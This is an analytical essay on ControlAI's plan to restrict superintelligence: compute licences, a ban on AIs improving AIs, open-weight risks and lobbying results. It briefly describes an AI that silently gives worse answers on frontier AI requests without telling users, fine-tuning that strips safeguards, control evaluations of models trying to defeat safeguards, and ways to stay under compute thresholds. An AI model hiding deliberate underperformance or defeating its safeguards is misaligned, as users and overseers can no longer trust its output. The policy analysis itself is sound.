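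If the risks come mostly from deployment, and deployment is slow, governments have time to notice and correct problems. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. A resilient society prepares for some capable models to spread, for example by patching its software faster, whereas a nonproliferation policy tries to prevent that spread. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Its harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies, including inequality, which keeping AI from most people would hardly reduce.

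This is a serious problem for ControlAI. If superintelligence is not coming, ordinary people could lose their chatbots for nothing.

Scher and colleagues answer that resilience is a good aim but cannot protect against every danger. Some technologies favour the attacker, and biological weapons may be one of them. Even where defence eventually wins, AI that can attack computer networks may arrive before anyone has secured them. They add that slow adoption in hospitals is weak evidence that a company will be slow to use AI in its own research, and that a lone attacker doesn't need anyone else to adopt it.

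Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and do not estimate how likely others are, while ControlAI is planning for a much worse outcome. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A chance of catastrophe that high could justify strict rules even if AI will most likely be a normal technology. To rule out ControlAI's approach, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that catastrophe is very unlikely, and a history of slow adoption can't show that by itself.

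### Would restrictions on open weights backfire?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, accepts that open weights are risky but thinks restrictions could increase the danger. The paper discusses access restrictions in general and does not single out ControlAI.

Most countries cannot train a frontier model. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offer the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI runs on. The United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. For almost everyone else, downloading a finished model is one of the few ways to have AI that a foreign company can't switch off. If governments restrict open weights and offer no supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unofficial channels, foreign cloud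 companies or suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what is going on.

Gomes says only that restrictions may displace risk, and his evidence, which is mostly indirect, supports no more than that. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or knew that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but the smuggling involved chips rather than model weights, and an employee who uses a public chatbot against company policy isn't turning to a more dangerous model.

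He also points out that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from closed models too. Researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. This is a good argument against treating closed models as safe, but OpenAI can inspect the training examples or close the service, which a publisher of open weights cannot do.

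Gomes would build the controls into chips, which would keep a signed record of large training runs, report regularly to an authority, and lose some capabilities if they missed a report. A third rule would bind frontier models to approved installations so that nobody could copy them without permission. This rule would clearly restrict how people deploy models, although Gomes says his rules don't. A model that people can't copy to their own machines isn't open-weight in the usual sense. On frontier models, Gomes is therefore much closer to ControlAI than the title of his paper suggests.

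Miotti offers countries such as Nigeria a share of GUARD's results, but this doesn't resolve Gomes's concern about dependence, because GUARD would decide what to share. A firm right of access in the treaty would help, as would permission to keep using older open models.

Other writers disagree about whether open models should get lighter treatment. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) argues that any reason for the government to supervise safety controls on closed models applies to open ones too. Opponents reply that supervising these controls on open models would be pointless because users can remove them in minutes. If so, a reviewer should test the model without its safeguards and use the results to decide whether the developer may publish it.

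In the United States, such a decision might not survive in court. A LessWrong post with almost the same title as Gomes's paper, *The Open Weight Paradox*, notes that American courts have treated computer code as protected speech, so a rule that stops someone from publishing it must meet a very strict test. Courts might treat a model's weights differently, because nobody writes them the way a programmer writes code. The Commerce Department's export rule of January 2025 let developers publish open weights without a licence, because the department judged that the benefits currently outweighed the risks. It moved to withdraw the whole rule that May. ControlAI's training licence has a legal advantage over a separate release licence, because it regulates the use of a data centre before there is anything to publish.

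## Can a ban on AIs improving AIs be defined and enforced?

A Narrow Path forbids AIs from playing "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". Programmers may use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on a language model, to correct typos or write "trivial functions", but developers may not have a language model train itself by optimizing its own parameters, such as its weights. Most work at an AI company falls somewhere between these examples, so its legality depends on what "major" means.

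ControlAI left the word out of its later brief for lawmakers. This makes the rule clearer, but taken literally, the rule would also forbid the typo corrections.

### The October 2024 critique

The reader of the launch post who wanted to drop the ban on AIs improving AIs, partly to lower the safety tax, had explained why in a short critique that month. The reader called this ban extreme, but considered the bans on breakout and unbounded AI reasonable, and perhaps the ban on superintelligence too.

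Part of the critic's complaint is that the boundary is unclear. Many programmers have an AI assistant write a new function and then edit the result. They could often have written it themselves more slowly, so the assistant mostly adds speed. The critic couldn't tell how much of a speedup would make the assistant's contribution major.

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time writing code, and an assistant makes that part four times as fast. Her work now takes

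0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.7

of the time it took before, so she gets about 1.4 times as much done. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that is major. Miotti would leave such cases to the courts, which already interpret vague words like "reasonable". But a lawsuit can take years, and a company may release several generations of models before the judgment.

The critic expected AI companies to push hard against the boundary as well, because research is their main business and the ban directly hinders it.

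The critic also doubted that the ban adds much to the other three. It would help against an accident in which AIs improve one another so fast that a dangerous model appears before anyone meant to build it, but the critic called the likelihood of this controversial. It would also help against malicious people who use AI to build such a model sooner, though the critic thought other measures would deal with them better.

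The critic would mostly be right if a regulator enforced the other bans perfectly. Every new model would need its own safety case, however its developer made it, and no company could get several generations ahead. But a regulator may not learn of a model until it exists, and may accept a bad safety case. A ban on using AIs to improve AIs gives the regulator something to look for before the model exists. This ban is most useful if the others work badly, which is likely while nobody knows how to write a safety case for a general system. The critic held the view only "semi-weakly" and said there might be a strong counterargument.

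As an alternative, the critic suggested simpler conditions based on control evaluations, which test whether the safeguards around a model would hold even if the model tried to defeat them. These evaluations are well suited to the danger of a model breaking out, but a company could pass them and still automate its research faster than outsiders could follow.

### Found systems

Miotti and colleagues replied under the launch post by asking whether the ban still seemed too onerous given the policy that enforces it. They said the policy affects a very small subset of AI activities and does not affect most innocuous software, because it applies only to found systems and not to code that people write.

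The reader responded by asking whether the definition applies to nearly all useful AI systems today, such as ChatGPT, whose weights come from optimization. If so, the reader wrote, the ban is still fairly onerous.

A Narrow Path exempts handwritten code from its ban on AIs improving AIs. That exemption covers most systems only if one counts all software, including databases and spreadsheets. Every large language model is a "found system", meaning one produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by hand, and so is AlphaFold. A company that wants to automate its research will use a language model, so the exemption does little to help it.

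The definition is useful because it allows ordinary training. Training a model means running a handwritten program that improves an AI, so a ban on all software that improves AI would outlaw machine learning. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti described his target as grown AIs that improve other grown AIs, which excludes ordinary training because people wrote the program that does it. But the definition does not settle how much a found system may contribute, so the regulator still has to interpret "major role".

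### Three ordinary cases

The most common case is a coding assistant that writes training code. The definition of found systems doesn't help here, since both the assistant and the new model are found systems. Counting lines of code would be a poor test, because a one-line fix to how a program adjusts the weights can matter more than a thousand lines that draw charts. A better test would be who had the idea. If a researcher invents a training method and the assistant types it out, the researcher has played the major role, but if the assistant proposes the method and the researcher only approves it, the assistant has. An inspector would need the record of their conversation to tell which happened, and staff who knew this could easily phrase their requests so that the ideas seemed to be their own.

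A Narrow Path would allow automated hyperparameter search, a technique older than language models, if people wrote the search program. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. The program trains many models with different settings and keeps the best, without a person picking the winner. With five settings and four possible values for each, it has 4^5 = 1,024 combinations to try.

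More advanced search programs fit a small statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next combination. Under a literal reading, this model is also a found system, because the program finds its parameters by optimization. It may have only a dozen parameters and be useless for anything else, so the ban needs an exemption for small, specialized systems. The critic also objected that a coding assistant might write the search program, which could be twenty lines long and trivial to write, yet start a thousand training runs.

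In the third case, one model generates training data for another. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model, to train six smaller models. R1 clearly played a major role, so the ban would apply. But a small model trained to imitate a larger one is usually weaker than the original, which is far from an intelligence explosion. The ban would also affect safety training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, companies usually train a second model to predict how people would rate answers, then use it to score far more answers than people could. That second model is a found system, and its scores shape the chatbot's behaviour. ControlAI's brief has no exception for this.

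*Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, a June 2025 exercise archived in Longterm Wiki, also found vague definitions in the plan and called its policies on AI capabilities technically unsound. It recommended a moratorium on all general AI systems until the tools for analyzing them catch up. Inspectors could enforce that more easily because it would no longer matter whether a human or an AI had written the code, but it would mean giving up far more.

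*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs, and guesses that this would make people perhaps 20% safer. Under such a rule, a programmer could use a coding assistant as long as she checked its work. An inspector can see whether somebody approved each change, but would find it much harder to tell whether that person understood it, particularly if an AI produces hundreds of changes a day.

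### How far companies have automated their research

Several frontier AI companies openly aim to automate AI research, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, according to an August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Miotti recalled in the 2024 interview that Sam Altman had once called recursive self-improvement so dangerous that OpenAI would never do it.

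IFP looks at two skills that AI would need for this: software engineering and research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. Anthropic has reported progress in both. In a long-running experiment on speeding up the training of an AI model, its models now do significantly better than people given the same amount of time. Over eight months, its models also became much better at open-ended tasks from its technical staff, where the problem is not clearly specified and the model has to choose among several approaches. IFP considers the evidence on research taste less clear.

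These are Anthropic's own measures, and the company benefits if investors believe its models are good at research. IFP writes that a proper evaluation needs more than open letters and companies' private studies.

Skill at writing code is also a weak guide to how much faster research will become. If the researcher who spends 40% of her time on code got all of it instantly, the other 60% of her work would still take as long as before, so she would be at most about 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). The open-ended tasks are closer to what ControlAI wants to limit, because the model has to decide what to try.

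IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, and cites a simple forecast by METR, a group that tests AI models, that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It found only limited evidence that automation has sped up AI progress so far. Anthropic's benchmarks suggest that its Mythos models started a faster trend, but independent benchmarking by the research organization Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. Full automation might only maintain the present trend, for example if a shortage of data limits further gains.

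This evidence strengthens the case for some limit, because the practice Miotti wanted to stop in 2024 has grown with each recent release of new models. It also somewhat weakens the complaint that the definition is fuzzy. A system that chooses which experiments to run plainly plays a major role, even if people can argue about whether an assistant that finishes a programmer's lines does.

The same evidence makes ControlAI's version of the ban much harder to adopt. The more research tasks a company has handed to AI, the more people it would have to find to take them back. The ban could also stop useful safety research. In another experiment that IFP describes, Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for about as long as two human researchers, five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97%, and the researchers improved it by 23%. ControlAI would forbid this work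 if finding a better way to supervise AI counts as improving AI.

The ban comes too late to keep AI out of AI research, but a limit on full automation could still come in time, and ControlAI should rewrite the rule to set one. The new rule could let models write code and run experiments, but forbid them to choose the direction of research on a more capable successor or to start its training without approval from a named person. Inspectors would still have to judge whether the approval was real, but they would no longer need to read every function in the code.

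AI systems might not want to improve themselves. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to do so would have reason to fear more capable systems, including its own successors, much as people do. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume and that regulators should focus more on other risks. Even if he is right about what an AI would want, a company can order a model to help build its successor, and the model may obey. ControlAI's ban applies to companies as well as models.

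### How Anthropic limits outside users

Anthropic already restricts some use of its models for AI research, although its restriction works in almost the opposite way to ControlAI's. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes the June 2026 system card, or technical report, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the system card, Anthropic made Claude less effective at requests related to frontier language model development, such as building training infrastructure and designing AI chips. ControlAI would leave chip design legal.

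This suggests that a company can enforce a rule based on the subject of a request without measuring how large a role the model plays. But Anthropic hides the restriction from the user, so a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether Claude was unable to give a better one or was restricted from doing so. A regulator that used the same method should make companies disclose the restriction.

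Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic still lets its own staff use its best model for frontier research. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, he argued that the frontier therefore keeps advancing while the imbalance of power grows. He does not want to slow recursive self-improvement and would rather open it to as many people as possible. But he thinks a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should make sure it can't use the model for this purpose itself. He is right that consistency requires this, because if the danger is AI that speeds up frontier research, it is greatest at the company with the strongest model and the most chips.

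The restriction also works only while Anthropic runs the model. ControlAI's ban would cover using an open-weight model to write training code on a private server, but a regulator could hardly detect this unless the resulting training run was large enough to attract attention.

### Pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government for something milder than the immediate ban ControlAI wants. Their letter, which IFP quotes, asks the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories believe that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that governments should have the option of slowing it later.

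The economist Noah Smith calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the pacing debate. He published *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, by Tim Fist and Saif Khan of IFP, on his blog. IFP complains in its own report that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" could mean almost anything.

IFP's own definition relies on thresholds, which researchers would set by working out which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what point. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as putting existing AI to wider use, making further automation safer, or helping society withstand new dangers. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The Anthropic experiment on AI safety would be encouraged under such a rule.

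IFP wants governments to prepare by learning more. Its 23 recommendations include having companies publish information on how far they have automated their research, and having Congress require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark presents these ideas in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, and writes that they would give countries more options as powerful systems arrive (Clark, 2026). They would also support ControlAI's plan, because a regulator can't enforce a limit on automated research without knowing how much of it there is.

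IFP leaves the thresholds open. It asks, for instance, whether pacing should apply to research above a certain speed or to research on particular capabilities. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* gives a number for speed. It treats AI as dangerous once it could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23, which would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of research tasks. Suppose that better methods used to halve the computation needed for a given result every year. At three times that pace, the computation needed would halve three times in a year, and the same chips would achieve as much as

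2^3 = 8

times as many chips using the old methods. Forethought compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without using any more computation for training.

A threshold of this kind avoids arguments about typos and trivial functions. It also allows the partial automation of 2026, unless the companies have sped up far more than independent measurements show. But the speed of progress is hard to measure. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's benchmarks already give conflicting results on whether progress has accelerated, and a company that wanted to avoid the threshold would choose whichever showed the slower trend. If a regulator took six months to resolve the dispute while progress ran at three times the old pace, the company's methods would become 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as efficient in that time. A regulator should therefore set the threshold well below the speed it considers dangerous,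 and should have the right to pause the most automated projects while it checks the figures.

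## Can compute limits contain capable models?

Better training methods would weaken ControlAI's licences even if people found all of them without help from AI. One reader of the launch post by Miotti and colleagues called this the plan's primary weakness, because governments can't easily block progress in algorithms by monitoring large data centres. The licences are based on computation, so if a given ability takes less computation every year, a fixed training threshold of 10^25 FLOP lets through a more capable model every year.

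A limit might even speed up the search for better methods. A company barred from starting a larger training run would probably ask its researchers to get more out of the computation it is allowed.

### Ways to stay below a threshold

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti gave the switch to the Chinchilla scaling laws as an example of a better method. In 2021 DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. It then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying weights by tokens and then by six gives about 5 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 6 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did clearly better on most tests, but an inspector who counted FLOP would have seen hardly any difference between the two models.

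A developer can also train a model on text written by a stronger model. Much of the web is repetitive or wrong, while a strong model can write clear explanations and worked solutions, so the new model learns more from each token. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes Microsoft's Phi models, which learned partly from textbook-style questions written by GPT-3.5. On benchmarks, the Phi models matched or beat models with about twice as many weights. The real advantage was probably smaller, because benchmarks look a lot like textbook questions.

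Public weights make this much easier, because nobody can cut off a user who harvests answers from a private copy. Generating text costs about two FLOP per weight for each token, so a billion tokens from Llama 3.1 405B take

2 × 405 billion × 1 billion ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP,

less than a ten-thousandth of the training threshold. The licence would not count the far larger computation that went into Llama itself.

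Some gains in capability come after training. Reasoning models such as o1 use more computation per answer by writing out long chains of working before they reply. A user can also run a model many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, and a simple program can recognize a correct solution. In 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Repeated attempts work much better for breaking into a computer, where the attacker knows at once whether an attempt has succeeded, than for designing a pathogen, where testing each attempt requires a laboratory.

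Miotti told the interviewer that such techniques challenge the approach but don't invalidate it, because the plan's bans don't depend on computing power. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI also argues that if a model becomes dangerous only with an enormous amount of computation per task, it may need a large cluster, which the authorities would already be monitoring.

Finally, a developer could train parts of a model separately and join them. It might make ten copies of a small base model, train each on a different subject with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and combine them into a system that routes each token to the most suitable copies. The total would be 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the threshold, though no single run would cross it. The result would almost certainly be weaker than one model trained with the same total, because the chemistry copy would learn nothing from the physics copy's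 training. Researchers have made the method work with fairly small models, which is weak evidence that it would work at the frontier.

The regulator could write a rule that closes this gap by adding up the parts, but finding them would be harder, since the copies don't need to exchange data until the end. Spreading a single training run over many sites leaves more traces. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the suspicious data transfers, or that governments could limit the memory of clusters they don't monitor, but neither measure would do much against ten separate runs.

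### How fast the computation needed falls

Suppose that the computation needed for a fixed level of ability falls threefold a year. Between October 2024, when ControlAI published the plan, and December 2026, 26 months pass. What took 10^25 FLOP at the start then takes

10^25 ÷ 3^(26/12) ≈ 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

If the computation falls sixfold a year, it takes about 2 × 10^23.

Nobody knows well how fast the computation needed for language models is falling. Kembery cites an estimate that it halves every 8.4 months, which means it falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval is 5.3 to 13 months, or a factor of 4.8 to 1.9 a year. Estimates collected in *The Closing Window* range from threefold to sixtyfold. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different things. A newcomer who can learn from a stronger model's answers will save much more computation than one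 who only has a better training method.

The compute licence has the same problem as the training licence. In October 2024, a cluster just below the licence's threshold would have needed almost eight years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how long such a cluster would need to train an equally capable model in December 2026.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | FLOP needed in December 2026 | Time on a cluster that needs no licence |
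|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2 years |
| 2.7 times | 1.2 × 10^24 | 11 months |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 6 times | 2 × 10^23 | 2 months |
| 60 times | 1.4 × 10^21 | 10 hours |

It is hard to believe that the rate in the last row held for the whole period, because a university group could then train a model at about the level of GPT-4 from scratch overnight. But even a rate of three, which is near the low end of the estimates, is enough for somebody with neither kind of licence to finish such a model within a year.

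Chips also get cheaper. Kembery cites a think-tank projection that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability will fall about a thousandfold in five years. On that trend, training a model in 2029 as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car.

A model at the level of GPT-4 is not a catastrophe, and people have lived with open ones since 2024. So it may not matter that the licences become less able to contain models at that level, as the table shows. ControlAI's main concern is how long the licences would hold back a dangerous model, which depends on how much computation such a model takes. Nobody knows that amount.

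Suppose it takes 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, a thousand times the training threshold. At threefold a year, a developer could train it without a licence after 6.3 years, and at sixfold after 3.9 years. For the threshold to last 20 years, the computation needed could fall by no more than

1000^(1/20) ≈ 1.4 times a year,

which means halving every two years instead of every 8.4 months. If the dangerous model takes more than 10^28 FLOP, the plan has more room, but at threefold a year it would have to take 3.5 × 10^34 to give ControlAI its 20 years. Progress may slow down by itself, as Kembery allows, because there must be some minimum of computation below which no method works. It would be reckless to rely on reaching that minimum soon.

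*Proactive If-Then Safety Cases*, by the reader who raised the objection, proposes that governments fund tests of how quickly algorithms could improve. This would give the regulator a much better basis for its thresholds than a range from three to sixty. But a successful test would produce a better training method, so the testers would have to keep their results as secret as a frontier model's weights.

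### How closely open models follow closed ones

Better methods reach the public fastest through open-weight models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Meta published a model of similar ability, Llama 3.1 405B, 16 months later. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek published R1, which did about as well on mathematics and programming tests.

Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and the tests may overstate how close the later models came, because developers can tune a model for well-known benchmarks. A model that matches o1 on mathematics problems may still be much worse at an unfamiliar job. Even so, a government that saw a dangerous ability appear in a closed model could not count on having more than a year before anybody could download something similar.

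The followers have also managed with little computation. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the run took about

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is slightly less compute than DeepSeek-V3 used and under a third of the training threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about half the threshold amount. Even if every country had adopted ControlAI's training licence in 2024, it would not have covered any of these three models.

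### Lowering the thresholds

ControlAI could reply that the regulator's board can lower the thresholds without a new law. Other advocates of thresholds also expect to adjust theirs. LawAI advised California that lawmakers will need to update quantitative thresholds because they are particularly likely to become obsolete, partly as algorithms become more efficient. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that its limits are low partly because methods will improve before any agreement takes effect.

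Lowering the thresholds works for a few years. To keep up with a threefold annual fall, the board would have to cut both thresholds to about a hundredth of their original values by December 2028. A developer would then need a licence to train with more than 10^23 FLOP, and the owner of a single H100 would need one to operate it. Soon afterwards the rule would cover gaming computers, and enforcing it would require the intrusive searches that Miotti's early controls are meant to avoid.

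A falling threshold would also cover more and more harmless work. Kembery points out that small models are cheap to run and can work on a person's own device, which protects their privacy. He adds that nobody has settled what evidence should justify changing a threshold or what procedure to follow. This is a practical problem for ControlAI's board because developers would oppose each cut. If the board took two years to agree on one, the threshold would be nine times too high by then.

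A safety margin below a compute cap doesn't last long either. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre would return developers to ordinary liability if their models stay below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than his hard caps. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a tenfold margin lasts about two years.

The board could instead also count the computation used to train any model that wrote some of the training data. A model trained on Llama 3.1's answers would then start at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and its developer would need a licence at once. This rule would be sensible for developers who set out to copy a stronger model. But chatbots have written a good deal of the recent web, so almost every new model would start with a huge total unless the board exempted text that developers merely found online. A developer could exploit that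 exemption by posting a stronger model's answers on a website and then collecting them.

### Relying on the bans

ControlAI can also answer that its four bans apply to models of any size. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, its later campaign aimed at lawmakers, keeps this approach by calling for bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on precursors such as automated hacking and automated AI research, alongside a licensing system.

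The bans would stop most established companies, which have offices, investors and something to lose. They would be much less effective against a small group that publishes a model anonymously, because there would be no large training run for the regulator to detect beforehand.

None of the four bans covers a person who finds a better training method and posts it online. ControlAI would forbid AIs from doing this research, which would help if AI is doing a large share of it, but people could continue. This is a serious omission in a plan that depends on limiting computing power. MIRI justifies FLOP thresholds by arguing that training computation tracks capability reasonably well, and ControlAI could argue the same. But MIRI adds that this holds especially when an agreement restricts algorithmic progress, so Scher and colleagues restrict the research as well as the chips.

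Barnett goes further in *The Closing Window*, arguing that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He thinks enforcement might be possible because relatively few people can advance the frontier, and others might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme. But researchers could move to a country that refuses inspections, and monitoring them would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research.

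Restricting research is a much greater imposition than licensing data centres because it would limit what people may study and publish. It could also hold back useful work, since a method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train usually makes a medical one cheaper too. ControlAI has good political reasons to leave research restrictions out of its plan, but without them it can't expect the licences to last 20 years unless progress slows for some other reason.

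### Whether the best models will always need the most chips

ControlAI's defenders might accept all this and reply that the most capable models will still come from the largest clusters, because new methods help every developer. If a method makes training nine times as efficient, a company with 10^27 FLOP can do what once took 9 × 10^27, but small developers gain by the same factor and stay as far behind as before. Large companies can also test more ideas, including on large models, where many ideas that worked on small ones fail.

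Llama 3.1 405B is some evidence that the leading companies did not have secret methods a hundred times as efficient as Meta's. Meta described its methods in detail, and they were conservative, yet the model came close to the best closed models of its day with a comparable amount of computation. If the leading companies had had such an advantage, their models should have been much further ahead.

This is a good argument about who will build the first dangerous model, but it applies better to a race than to ControlAI's plan, which stops the leaders. Suppose regulators hold companies at a fixed level of ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP to reach, and a small developer can manage 10^25. In a race, the small developer would stay behind. If the leaders were held in place and methods improved threefold a year, it would catch up in about two years and could then pass them unless someone stopped it.

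A company's lead also doesn't make weaker models harmless. If an open model can help somebody build a biological weapon, it can still do so when a company has a better one. The company's model might help defenders develop a vaccine or repair software, so a lead gives them some time, but how much this helps depends on how quickly they use it.

### Public weights over 20 years

*The Closing Window* lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could undo each one. Barnett considers five almost impossible to reverse. Two are continued progress in algorithms and new paradigms, including using more computation per answer. The other three are developing a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing a model that can run and copy itself without people.

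Barnett thinks chips are easier to recover than model weights, although he thinks widespread proliferation of hardware might also be permanent. Tracking new chips would be fairly simple as long as very few factories make them. By contrast, the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and fit on a cheap portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

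Even keeping the weights private may not be enough. Training leaves many copies and saved versions on different machines, and no one has found a way to prove to a rival state that a developer has deleted them all. Barnett therefore thinks authorities should monitor how a developer uses its chips as soon as its catastrophically dangerous model exists. ControlAI's plan would let a regulator order a company to delete a model, but the regulator could not be sure the company had complied.

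His definition of such a model includes any model that someone could modify into one. This is the right definition for a 20-year plan, and it makes approving an open release much harder. People will keep modifying published weights with newer methods, so a model that passes every test in 2026 may be easy to turn into something dangerous in 2036.

Because publication is permanent, small yearly risks add up. If the chance that a dangerous model gets out is 5% each year, whether through publication, theft or a country outside the treaty, the chance that one gets out within 20 years is

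1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

To keep the total risk over 20 years below 10%, governments would have to hold the yearly risk to about 0.5%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a plan that would work well for three years might be hopeless over 20.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, or how much spread of hardware is too much. He concludes that governments should act early. Given that uncertainty, they could also have decades, so his conclusion depends on early action having few drawbacks. Some of his recommendations meet that condition. States could record where AI chips are, build location checks into new ones, protect whistleblowers, and require companies to report what their models can do. Selling fewer chips to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead would have greater drawbacks, above all for countries that want AI a foreign company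 can't switch off.

Governments could adopt the inexpensive measures without accepting the rest of ControlAI's plan, and they would know much sooner if the licences had stopped working. But these measures would not be enough to keep the plan's 20-year promise. ControlAI should either add limits on research that makes general-purpose models cheaper to train, and justify the downsides of those limits, or present its compute thresholds as a way to gain perhaps five years to find something better.

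## Would governments adopt the plan and keep to it?

The plan's compute limits, bans and restrictions on research depend on governments passing them into law and continuing to enforce them. ControlAI began briefing British lawmakers in the autumn of 2024. By December 2026 it had won over many of them, but no national government had adopted the plan.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

In its campaign, the Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI writes policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. It then explains the danger to everyone with a part in making laws, including civil servants and journalists, and asks them to take a position. Any citizen or group can do the same. ControlAI expects countries to pass the measures at home first and then build pressure for a treaty.

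ControlAI gives its reasons for the DIP in *Designing the DIP*, archived in Longterm Wiki. It objects that organizations that test AI for dangerous behaviour, such as METR, have no plan beyond hoping that a government or company will act on a bad result. The DIP has a similar gap, because a lawmaker can agree that superintelligence is dangerous and still vote against every licence and ban in *A Narrow Path*.

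ControlAI tried the method in Britain first. In less than three months, more than 20 parliamentarians supported the campaign, over a third of those it had briefed. Miotti (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in Britain, Canada and Germany by March 2026, plus more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. The latest figure for British supporters is more than 125, according to Alex Sobel, a Labour MP in the coalition.

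| Country | Briefed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Over 150 parliamentarians, and the Prime Minister's office | More than 125 supporters in Parliament, and a bill |
| Canada and Germany | More than 100 lawmakers between them | Hearings in the Canadian Parliament and a statement signed by Canadian politicians |
| United States | More than 90 congressional offices | A draft bill shared with offices of both parties |

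ControlAI did almost all of this counting itself. Outsiders can check the supporters, whose names it publishes, but not the briefings. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, written by the employee who held the British meetings, reports over 150 of them "with cross-party UK parliamentarians and their teams", so some may have been with staff rather than the politicians themselves.

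Even so, the British result is impressive for a small group. The meetings were probably the main reason. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent over 10,000 emails to gain five to ten supporters, or at least a thousand emails per supporter. This comparison makes the meetings look slightly more effective than they are, because lawmakers who agree to meet are probably already interested.

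The 125 parliamentarians in the coalition are less than a tenth of the more than 1,400 members of the two Houses of Parliament. They have also agreed to less than the full plan. Sobel says the coalition recognizes superintelligence as a national security threat and supports binding rules for the most powerful AI. Someone who wants only compulsory testing could agree to both.

Canadian supporters signed a stronger statement, asking Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that prohibits superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. The signatories include four Conservative MPs, seven senators and a Bloc Québécois MP who signed for all of his party's MPs. ControlAI has also testified before two committees in each house of the Canadian Parliament.

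### The British bill

The House of Lords discussed superintelligence twice in early 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 8 January, one peer urged the government to prevent its development in Britain and push for an international ban. On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive and how superintelligence would affect the country. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts think AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, and he pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute.

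Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted, on 8 September. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it and to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers. If all the signatories also belong to Sobel's coalition, a little over half of its members asked for the ban.

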